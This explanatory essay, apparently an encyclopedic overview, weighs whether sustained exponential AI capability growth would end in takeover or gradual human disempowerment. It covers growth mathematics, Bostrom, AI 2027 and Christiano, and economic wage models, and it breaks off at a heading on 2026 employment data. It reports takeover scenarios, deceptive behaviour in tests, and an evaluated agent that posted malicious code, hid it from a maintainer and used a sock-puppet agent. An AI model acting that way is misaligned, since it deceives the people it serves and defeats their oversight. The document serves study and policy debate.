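# Whether sustained exponential growth in AI capability would lead to AI dominance

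## What exponential growth, capability and dominance mean here

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly for more than a decade, and several measures of its progress have grown by a roughly constant factor each year. Some researchers argue that if this growth continues, machines will decide humanity's future, either because they seize control or because people are gradually left with no role. Others, including roboticists and AI researchers, think that growth will slow or that the argument is based on a mistaken view of what machines are like. Versions of the worry go back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the research for policymakers. Some experts consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others hold that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will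 catch dangerous behavior in time.

### Exponential growth and its look-alikes

A quantity grows exponentially if it grows by the same factor in every equal period. Write C0 for its level at the start, t for the time elapsed and T for the doubling time, which is how long the quantity takes to double. Then

C(t) = C0 · 2^(t/T)

After one doubling time the exponent equals 1 and the level is 2 · C0. After two it is 4 · C0, and after ten it is 1,024 · C0. "Exponential" describes the pattern of growth, which can be fast or slow. An economy that grows 2 percent a year is growing exponentially, with a doubling time of about 35 years.

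Four different rules fit a quantity that starts at 1 and is about 2 a year later. Linear growth adds 1 every year. Exponential growth doubles the quantity every year. An S-curve (logistic or sigmoid growth) looks exponential at first and then flattens towards a limit, which is 100 in the table. Under the fourth rule, shown in the last column, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

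| Year | Linear | Exponential | S-curve | Shrinking doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 7.5 | 10.4 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 13.9 | 28.8 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 39.3 | 415 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 72.1 | about 39,700 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 91.2 | no finite value |

In year 3 the exponential stands at 8 and the S-curve at 7.5, a gap that noise would hide in most real measurements. By year 10 the exponential is eleven times the S-curve. In the last column, the first doubling takes 1 year, the second 0.9 years, the third 0.81 years, and so on. These times never add up to more than ten years, so infinitely many doublings would have to fit in a decade, which no real process can achieve. This pattern outgrows every exponential, although people often call it exponential too. An argument that depends on it needs more evidence than one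 that depends on steady doubling.

The formula also explains why people who expect the growth to last seldom worry about exactly where the dangerous level lies. The time needed to reach a level C* is T · log2(C*/C0), so a level a thousand times higher takes only about ten more doublings to reach. If the quantity doubles every year, misjudging the dangerous level by a factor of a thousand means misjudging the date by about ten years.

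### Nobody measures capability itself

Capability means what an AI system can do. It cannot be measured directly, so every published curve plots a proxy, such as a test score, the length of the tasks a model completes (the "time horizon" that the evaluation group METR tracks) or a model's error in predicting unseen text ("pretraining loss").

Saying that something has doubled makes sense only on a scale with equal steps and a true zero. Water at 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as water at 10, because 0 degrees is just the point where water freezes. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) calls for a scale of AI capability whose steps are at least as even as degrees of temperature, and argues that nobody has one. Each existing measure tracks something related to capability, but we don't know how large a gain in capability each step on the measure represents.

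Whether AI capability grows exponentially depends on which quantity is measured and on what scale. Suppose a model solves 10 percent of the problems on a test, which makes its odds of success 1 to 9, and those odds double every year. Its yearly scores are then 10, 18, 31, 47, 64, 78 and 88 percent, which form an S-curve. The odds grow exponentially, and their logarithm grows linearly. A reader might therefore conclude from accurate charts of the same results that progress is leveling off, accelerating or steady.

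Another defect of test scores is that they cannot rise above 100 percent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that scores on leading benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, often reach their ceiling within two years of the benchmarks' release. A score may therefore flatten only because the test has no harder problems left.

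Rising scores are also misleading. An informal essay, *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem*, gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 difficult mathematics problems. A model that solves half of them is not halfway to automating mathematics. If a new model gains 20 percentage points, it may have become much better at mathematics or learned a single skill that solves 60 similar problems, and the score alone does not show which. The essay recommends using such scores for rough rankings and keeping trend lines for measures with more natural units, like the time horizon or an AI agent's profit, though Lewis's objection applies to those measures too.

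Capability curves are still useful when their scales are distorted. If models can do something this year that they could not do last year, that gain is real whatever scale is used. The argument about dominance also depends more on whether machines overtake people in certain abilities than on the size of the gap, and a distorted scale can usually show which is ahead, even if it cannot show by how much.

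### Takeover and displacement

Dominance here means that machines, and no longer people, determine what happens to humanity. This could come about through takeover or displacement. In a takeover, AI systems seize control against people's will. In displacement, people lose their economic and political role to machines without anyone seizing control. Researchers call the political form of displacement "gradual disempowerment".

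Policy documents make nearly the same distinction under the term "loss of control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term both for people passively ceding control and for AI systems actively undermining control measures in pursuit of their own goals. The *International AI Safety Report* likewise separates active loss of control from a passive form, in which society comes to rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions that human control weakens. For severe cases, it also requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly. That condition is worth keeping in a definition of dominance because it excludes cases such as a program that runs out of control for a week until engineers shut it down.

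A dictator who ruled through obedient machines would be a catastrophe, but this would not be AI dominance, because a person would still be making the decisions. Dominance also does not require human extinction, since people could live long and comfortable lives under it and have no say in anything that mattered.

### The argument in five premises

The case for existential risk from AI fits into two lines. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, analyze it in that form: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. This is compact, but it hides most of the places where people disagree. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a longer chain in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) and assigned a probability to each step. The argument from exponential growth needs five premises:

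1. AI capability goes on growing exponentially.
2. This growth carries machines past people in the abilities that give power.
3. Machines acquire goals that conflict with those of people.
4. Superior capability becomes actual power over the world.
5. People do not stop or correct the process.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) summarizes Carlsmith's list of abilities that give power: scientific research, engineering, persuasion and manipulation, and strategy in business, war and politics.

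AI capability could keep growing exponentially and people could still stay in charge. Sustained exponential growth guarantees only that the measured quantity will eventually pass any finite level. Chess programs overtook the best human players decades ago and have kept improving, but only at chess. A machine might surpass every scientist and strategist and still have no aims of its own. It might have aims that conflict with ours but no access to money, factories or weapons. It might also have that access and lose it when its operators notice what it is doing.

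The *International AI Safety Report* also treats sufficient capability as only one of three conditions for an active loss of control. The other two are a propensity to use that capability harmfully and a deployment that provides the opportunity. Opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access and what it has permission to do. A customer service chatbot and a system with access to cloud computing may run on equally capable models, but only the second has much chance of copying itself to new machines.

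The abilities that would matter most are harder to test than mathematics. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of existing evaluations, finds loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible, but it attributes this to immature tests and warns against reading it as a sign of low risk.

The growth premise is also stronger than the conclusion requires. An S-curve that levels off well above human ability would also be enough, as would linear progress, given enough time. Carlsmith's version of the argument puts less weight than some others on very rapid growth in capabilities, or on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. But if capability doubled every year, it would go from a quarter of the human level to four times that level in four years, leaving little time to notice a problem,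 agree on a remedy and apply it. Exponential growth therefore supports the conclusion partly by making the last premise, that people fail to intervene, more likely.

The takeover argument needs all five premises to be true, so moderate doubts about each add up. If someone gave each premise an 80 percent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true would be about 33 percent. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any long argument. Each probability has to be estimated assuming the earlier premises are true, because the premises are not independent. For instance, machines with great strategic ability would be harder to stop.

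The displacement version drops the premise about conflicting goals. Machines may do exactly what their owners ask, but the owners may ask them to do work that used to give other people a livelihood, and later to make decisions that used to give those people a voice. Capability then leads to power because firms and governments hand tasks over to the machines, which don't have to seize anything. With the same invented figures, the remaining four premises are jointly about 41 percent likely. A proof that machines will never develop hostile or power-seeking goals would defeat the takeover argument but not the displacement argument.

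### What divides the speakers

Sarma and colleagues, writing about forecasts of human-level AI, judge that some of the dispute is only about words. They add that people with the same background, the same employer and the same data often still disagree widely about when such AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Language models drafted most of their paper's text under human direction.

In *Why They Disagree* (December 2025, revised September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong tried to measure this. They used several language models to break down what guests on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* said about AI risk between April 2018 and March 2026 into conclusions and supporting premises. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. They compared these in 9,182 pairs and judged that 82 percent of the pairs contradicted each other.

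Within those pairs they looked for root disagreements, meaning ones that would remain if the speakers settled everything else. About 40 percent of these were about cause and effect, 26 percent about forecasts and 11 percent about values. Factual claims made up almost two-fifths of what the speakers relied on, but only 19 percent of the root disagreements were about current facts. Most of the rest were about definitions. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree on the present state of the technology. They disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and about whether people could recover from a serious failure.

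Podcast guests are not a sample of experts, and the reasons they give may not be their real ones. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but extracting an argument is easier than deciding where two arguments conflict.

Koçak and colleagues sorted the arguments on existential risk under five questions: how quickly decisive capability can emerge; whether people can engineer the motivation, alignment and control of AI; whether the danger lies in human misuse or in machines acting on their own; whether advanced AI would be humanity's protector or its successor; and whether precaution is premature or overdue. The question about speed matches the premises on growth and on overtaking people, and the one about engineering covers both conflicting goals and the chance of correcting them. The successor question comes closest to displacement. None of the five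 directly addresses how capability would turn into power over the world. This comes up mainly under the question about speed, where two speakers argued that computing infrastructure takes years to build and that physical and network limits would slow any takeover.

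## The case that growth ends in machine takeover

The takeover argument draws on two lines of thought. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that machines able to design better machines would speed up progress and soon leave people far behind. Later, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil used the rate at which computing was getting cheaper to estimate when a machine could match a brain. Most people who now expect a takeover rely on some mixture of the two.

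### Machines that design better machines

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. The philosopher David Chalmers quotes the core of Good's argument in *The Singularity* (2010). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine would design better machines than people can, its successors would do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good wrote that people would then never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Chalmers's quotation ends before that condition, which later writers on takeover regard as the hard part.

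Chalmers rewrote the argument as a chain in which AI at least as intelligent as an average human is built, AI more intelligent than any human follows soon after, and superintelligence follows soon after that. He defined superintelligence as at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Each step assumes that nothing, such as a war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban, stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build others. "Soon" means within decades, so the chain can hold even if growth is slow. The chain ends at superintelligence, so the premises about goals, power and intervention need separate support.

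Chalmers distinguishes Good's explosion in machine intelligence from a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed for every two years of work by their designers. Once machines as capable as people take over the design work, the first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The whole series adds up to four years. Chalmers grants that physical limits would end the series early, but he thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near those limits.

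### Dates from the growth of computing

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs do a similar job. By his estimate a retina makes about a million detections of edges and motion, ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

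1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size, matching it takes 100 million MIPS.

Moravec checked this figure against chess. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his estimate for a brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. The check is weak because a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

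To estimate a date, Moravec asked when 100 million MIPS would cost about $1,000. Supercomputers in 1998 could do a few million MIPS, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he thought nobody would use one for work a person does cheaply. Computer capacity had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. If it kept doubling every 12 months, 100 million MIPS would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. Moravec pointed out that his curve was steeper than an exponential because the doubling time kept shrinking.

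Forecasts of this kind have been good at predicting hardware. Grace (2015), working for the research group AI Impacts, calculated that Moravec's graph implied a price of about $1 for a billion calculations per second in 2015. She estimated the actual price at $3. If prices halve every year, they were about a year and a half behind the forecast.

Forecasters have been much worse at predicting machine intelligence than at predicting processing power. In 1988 Moravec forecast human-level AI by 2010. He got the growth in processing power almost exactly right, according to *Hans Moravec*, a wiki page on the blog Astral Codex Ten, but human-level AI did not appear. Chalmers lists other predictions, including Good's that there would be an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known writers on AI risk, predicted the singularity by 2021, an estimate he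 has since dropped. Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* predicted human-level AI by 2030, which is still in the future, based on when people would be able to emulate a whole brain on a computer.

The hardware forecasts could be right while the others were wrong because even a fast computer needs the right program to act intelligently. Moravec assumed that AI improves at the same pace as researchers' computers. Chalmers thought software was the bigger bottleneck, and wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, now expect it much sooner. They extrapolate what AI systems can do and how much those systems speed up research, and no longer rely on comparing computers with brains.

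### A decisive lead and a single try

A machine could be more intelligent than any person and still lose a conflict with eight billion people. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder take control of the world. He argued that whether one AI project could gain such a lead depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence. If it takes days or weeks, the leading project will probably finish before its nearest rival has begun, but if it takes decades, rivals will have time to copy or steal the methods, and several projects will probably reach superintelligence at about the same time.

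A system with a large lead could use it to get further ahead. It could use research to build better tools, strategy to avoid resistance, and persuasion to recruit human helpers. Bostrom also argued that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, and that most goals would give it a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. While such a system was weak enough for people to shut down, it would have a reason to behave well, so good behavior in tests would be poor evidence of how it would behave once it no longer needed their approval. The philosopher Thorstad, a critic of the idea of an intelligence explosion, counts Bostrom and Chalmers among those who have defended it at length.

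In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), go further and argue that people would get only one try at making a superintelligent system safe. Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching early versions fail and fixing what went wrong, which works as long as people survive the failures. But all tests of a superintelligent system would have to take place while it was still too weak to take over. If the safety method failed once the system was strong enough, nobody would be able to fix it. This could happen even without deception, because a system that had been honest throughout testing might still act differently once it had new options.

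Yudkowsky and Soares also helped write *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a shorter statement of MIRI's position. *The Problem* argues that AI progress will not stop at human level, that superintelligent AI is very likely to pursue goals, and that those goals are very likely to be wrong. It predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, though it says a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent this.

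Proponents of the takeover case cite the board game Go as evidence that machines can pass people quickly. Within a year, AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. In chess the same climb took decades. But Go has fixed rules, a clear winner and unlimited practice games, none of which are available to someone trying to outmaneuver a government. Go shows that human level is no barrier, but it is much weaker evidence of how quickly machines would pass people in politics or war.

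### "AI 2027" as a worked case

Arguments like Bostrom's leave open who would do what, and when. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tries to supply those details in a dated story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain. They drew on trends, wargames, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI, and call the story their best guess at one of many possible futures. It has two endings, "race" and "slowdown". The table follows the race ending and matches each stage to the premise it depends on most.

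| Time in the story | What happens | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2026 | OpenBrain builds huge data centers and trains AI agents that speed up its own research | Capability keeps growing |
| First half of 2027 | AI systems take over the company's programming and then much of its research, and each model helps to build the next | Machines pass people in abilities that give power |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, a better AI researcher than any human, turns out to have aims of its own, because its training rewarded success and the appearance of honesty | Machines acquire conflicting goals |
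| October 2027 | Staff find evidence of this, the news leaks, and a committee of company and government officials decides to continue because China is close behind | People do not intervene |
| 2028–2030 | A successor loyal to Agent-4 advises the government and runs a fast-growing robot economy, then kills humanity with biological weapons | Capability becomes power |

People make their decisive mistake before the machines have any factories or weapons. By the time the AI has physical power, it is too late to stop it, so a failure could be irreversible without anyone noticing when it happens. In the slowdown ending, the committee makes the opposite choice. The company restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers and trains new models whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, but a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

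Capability grows the same way in both endings until they split, and they differ in what they assume about intervention. Kokotajlo and colleagues therefore don't claim that fast growth makes takeover certain. The story's vivid detail makes it less likely to come true exactly as written.

The scenario's timing is easier to check. When *AI 2027* came out, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the quantities they had predicted were growing at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the period from fully automated programming to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised their estimate of the pace to about 75 percent.

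The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, has changed its forecasts several times. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update changed little. In November the group made a much larger change, mainly because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate.

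Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast two milestones in their November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. One is the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. All the authors now think this will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development a great deal. Before the update, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only a 50 percent chance of its arriving before 2029. The other milestone is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, which they give a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

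Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI is speeding up current progress 1.7-fold, about five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months before, their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 percent. A surprise of that size is a reason both to take the new evidence seriously and to distrust the model. METR's estimate of the overall pace was also loose. METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues wrote the update quickly and say it may contain modeling errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusions.

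The forecasts cover only the premises about growth and AI surpassing people. For the other premises, the authors rely on their judgment that companies are not on track to align such a researcher, meaning to make its goals match what people want. They call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano gave the most prominent recent statement of the takeover view. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. He heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, held from November 9 to 11, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide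 what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

Christiano put the chance of takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, according to Wells. In an interview published a week later, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year at closer to 10 percent than 1 percent, and significantly higher if developers go full speed ahead without precautions. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He was speaking as a private citizen. These are one expert's judgments, and he did not present them as the output of a model.

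Christiano's argument combines accelerating growth with AI goals that go wrong. In the interview he said that companies are automating AI development itself, which could rapidly increase both the amount and the quality of the work going into it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that Christiano might have given a similar picture a decade ago, apart from the timing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that the date moved forward partly because of METR's findings and the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems produced in about a month.

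His worry about goals comes from reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for scoring well. In a September statement reported in Chinese by 凤凰网's *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026), he wrote that this training could lead AI agents to undermine human control, seek power and resources, and hide what they were doing, all to get more reward. He said recent incidents had shown this to be more than a theoretical possibility.

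He described one such incident in Toronto (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). In an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a task it had been given. It then tried to hide this from the person who maintained the code, and created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to make the request look reasonable. Deceiving people to complete an assigned task is bad, but it falls well short of trying to take over.

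Christiano also doubts that people would get much warning. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his view that AI could go from having fairly moderate effects to being superhuman in a few months. Models can already recognize some tests and adjust their behavior to what the evaluator seems to want, so a dangerous model might still pass. If a government tried to shut down a dangerous system, the system could recruit human allies and leave the public unsure whether the trouble came from AI, the companies or the government.

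He thinks companies should slow down now, before they need to, because they have not built the means to slow down later. In the interview he argued that weak security at the leading companies makes this urgent, since a rival could steal a model while its developer was holding it back for safety. He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them, which he thinks would take months, possibly up to a year. Constantin notes that he admits this view is not widely held.

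### What remains without acceleration

Almost everyone in this section expects growth to be faster than exponential. Good's argument implies it, Moravec's doubling times were shrinking, and both *AI 2027* and Christiano expect AI to speed up AI research. Acceleration is important to the case because it affects how far a leader can get ahead of its rivals and how much warning everyone else gets.

Suppose two AI projects follow the same growth curve, one of them a time L behind the other. If capability doubles every T, the leader's capability is

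2^(L/T)

times its rival's. With a six-month lead and a doubling time of one year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable, and under steady exponential growth that ratio never changes. If the doubling time shrinks to one month and the rival remains six months behind, the leader becomes 64 times as capable. (Both figures set aside the lack of a true scale for capability.) Bostrom's decisive lead is therefore much easier to reach if growth accelerates. Under steady exponential growth, several projects would probably stay close enough to check one another, and a single system would find it harder to defeat the rest.

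Human abilities, unlike those of a rival project, barely grow, so steady exponential growth still takes machines past people and keeps widening the gap. But steady growth somewhat weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that there will be only one try. If AI takes years to go from troublesome to unstoppable, it will probably cause serious but survivable failures along the way. People could study those failures and tighten the rules, as they do after plane crashes.

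But the extra time may be short. Lifland and colleagues ran several extrapolations for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Their full model, in which automation speeds up later research, gave a median of February 2027 when they fitted it to the 1.7-fold speed-up. A simpler calculation that held the recent pace steady gave July or September 2027. Another, which assumed that the speed-up reported by AI company staff would grow exponentially, gave mid-2028. The methods measure different things, so the gaps between them are only a rough guide, but leaving out further acceleration delays this milestone by roughly five months to a year and a half. Leaving it out would probably make a larger difference after the milestone, when AI systems would be doing most of the research. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) note in their August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that people disagree strongly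 about how much faster than exponentially METR's time horizon will grow, and that the answer can change the forecasts enormously.

Someone who expects a takeover under steady exponential growth also has to explain why people would see several years of failures and still not act. Christiano's answer is competition. Each developer reasons that someone else will build the dangerous system if it doesn't, and the United States might not conclude that development had become unsafe until an adversary already had the technology. Officials would then have to choose between continuing work they thought dangerous and stopping while a rival carried on. More warning would help only if companies and governments could agree to stop together.

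## The case that people are displaced without a takeover

People could be displaced even if every AI system were obedient. A company might replace its accountants, and a ministry its caseworkers, because software does the work more cheaply. Each decision may be sensible, but some researchers think enough such decisions would leave people with no say over their own future.

### Why institutions serve people

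Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) gave the best-known version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people control them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on people. Firms need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and until recently ideas could spread only through human minds. Whoever runs these institutions therefore has to keep enough people healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Even voting relies partly on this dependence, because a president who ignores an election result needs officials and troops to go along.

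If machines can do the same work for less, institutions depend less on people. Wages make up a smaller share of income, so what ordinary people want has less effect on what firms produce. A state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to pay for schools and hospitals, much as some oil-rich governments can neglect their citizens. If machines also do its policing, it no longer runs the risk that police officers will refuse an order. As AI systems produce more of what people read and watch, they could keep passing on ideas that used to have trouble spreading because they ruined everyone who held them.

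Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses in one of these systems speed up losses in the others. The owners of automated firms can spend their profits on lobbying, and the resulting laws can favor further automation. People normally use one institution to correct another, as when voters get the state to tax companies and support the unemployed. That remedy becomes less reliable if the state is also changing. People without wages would need payments from a government that no longer depended on them.

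People could be disempowered in relative or absolute terms. In relative disempowerment, their share of wealth and influence shrinks, though they may live more comfortably than before. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer get what they need to live, for instance because automated firms outbid them for land and energy.

Being needed and being treated well are less closely linked than the argument suggests. Slaveholders depended completely on the people they enslaved and treated them terribly. Rich countries support many retired people whose labor they don't need, but retired people vote, and most have working relatives who may one day need a pension themselves. We have little experience of a society in which almost nobody's work is needed, so history is only weak evidence for either side.

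In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to an economy that pursues endless growth. AI that faithfully served such an economy would also pursue growth, even at people's expense. They recommend changing the economy's goals and treating AI as a commons. Kulveit and colleagues' argument would also apply to an economy with more modest aims if machines did nearly all the work.

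### Harms that build up to a collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes another route to catastrophe without a takeover. Her "accumulative" hypothesis is that many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. She contrasts this with the "decisive" hypothesis, in which a superintelligent system causes the catastrophe abruptly.

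She illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent own more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Fake images and personalized propaganda have destroyed trust in public information, and governments watch their citizens closely. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Financial markets crash, riots break out, and governments that no longer trust one another cannot coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

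One objection is that civilizations have collapsed before and humanity has recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, so a local failure can quickly spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. Interconnection could make a collapse global, but that doesn't show that recovery would be impossible. A worldwide blackout and a war could kill enormous numbers of people and still leave survivors able to rebuild.

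Her scenario also ends with institutions that stop working, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario they keep working but stop serving people. Such a collapse would be a catastrophe but not AI dominance, because machines would not be running the world afterwards. It also requires less growth in capability, because much of the damage comes from deploying AI widely and badly.

### How a machine's running cost caps a wage

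The economic part of the displacement argument starts with a simple limit. If a machine can do a job as well as a person, no employer has a reason to pay the person more than the machine costs to run. Suppose an hour of bookkeeping by machine costs $120, a human bookkeeper earns $30 an hour, and the machine's cost halves every year. After t years the highest wage an employer would pay is

120 / 2^t dollars an hour.

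For the first two years the bookkeeper's wage is unaffected, because the machine is still too expensive. The machine's cost halves every year and reaches $30 at the end of the second. From then on it caps the wage, and the cap falls to $15 by the end of the third year and about 12 cents by the end of the tenth. The job could look safe until shortly before the wage began to fall. Moravec relied on the same kind of halving to forecast when a brain's worth of computing would cost $1,000.

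The traditional reply is comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo used to explain trade between countries. Someone who is worse at everything can still do useful work, because the more capable party has better uses for its time. Suppose a data center can spend an hour either on research worth $1,000 or on bookkeeping that would take a person ten hours. If it does the bookkeeping, its owner loses $100 of research for each hour of human work it replaces. Hiring a person at $30 an hour is cheaper, even though the machine is ten times as fast.

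That $100 depends on computing being scarce. If data centers multiply until another hour of research is worth only $50, an hour of machine bookkeeping costs $5 in lost research, and the bookkeeper can't earn more than that. Comparative advantage means people will have something to sell, but it doesn't guarantee they can live on the income.

### Higher wages and a vanishing share of income

The falling cap on wages does not account for changes in other prices. If machines also make food and housing much cheaper, a lower wage in dollars may buy more than before. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) modeled both effects in an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do all economically valuable work with enough computing. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and has advised the AI company Anthropic since May 2025.

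He distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Producing energy is a likely bottleneck, while the arts and hospitality may be supplementary. As computing grows without limit, machines come to do every kind of bottleneck work, although people may do some of it alongside them. If only people did a bottleneck job, the amount of that work would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and it would hold back the whole economy, so comparative advantage does not leave any bottleneck work to people alone.

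Once machines do some of every kind of bottleneck work, a person who competes with them earns

wage = A × (computing needed to replace that person's work),

where A is the amount of output that one more unit of computing produces. In the model A settles at a positive level, and so do wages, measured by what they can buy. People who do supplementary work that machines don't do earn less than this formula gives, since otherwise it would pay to automate their work too. Restrepo also doubts that people would insist on a human therapist or doctor if enough computing could provide a much better service.

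Total wages in the model never fall below their level before AGI. Restrepo reasons that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. If they earn more outside the zone, they are better off than before. Individuals can still lose badly, particularly when a new algorithm suddenly automates the last task in which their skills were scarce.

The guarantee on total wages holds only if computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. A zone without AGI also needs land and energy, and the automated economy would bid for both. Restrepo expects any loss to be limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of energy and land. He adds that people own these resources, so their combined income from wages and rents would still rise. People who own none of these resources would receive no rent, however, and could still lose income.

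Labor's share of total income goes to zero even if wages rise, because output grows with computing and wages don't. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. If replacing a person takes as much computing as a brain, eight billion people are equivalent to between 8 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^27 operations a second. Computing would have to reach about 99 times that amount before labor's share fell to at most 1 percent. That is 23 to 30 doublings from today's level, which would take a few decades if computing doubled every year and about twice as long if it doubled every two years. The result also requires that machines be able to do all the essential work.

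Other economic models give similar results. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) finds that labor's share of income falls toward zero in every canonical model of automation if automation goes far enough. The models differ mainly in how that happens.

Restrepo's results therefore challenge the prediction of mass poverty but support Kulveit and colleagues' claim that people would lose influence. He remarks that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that in an AGI world we would not be missed. His possible bottlenecks include decision making, national security and policing, so machines would do the jobs that now make governments depend on people. He suggests sharing the gains through a universal income or by distributing the returns on publicly owned computing, but someone would have to keep enforcing that arrangement after people could no longer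 exert pressure by striking.

### Employment data from 2026

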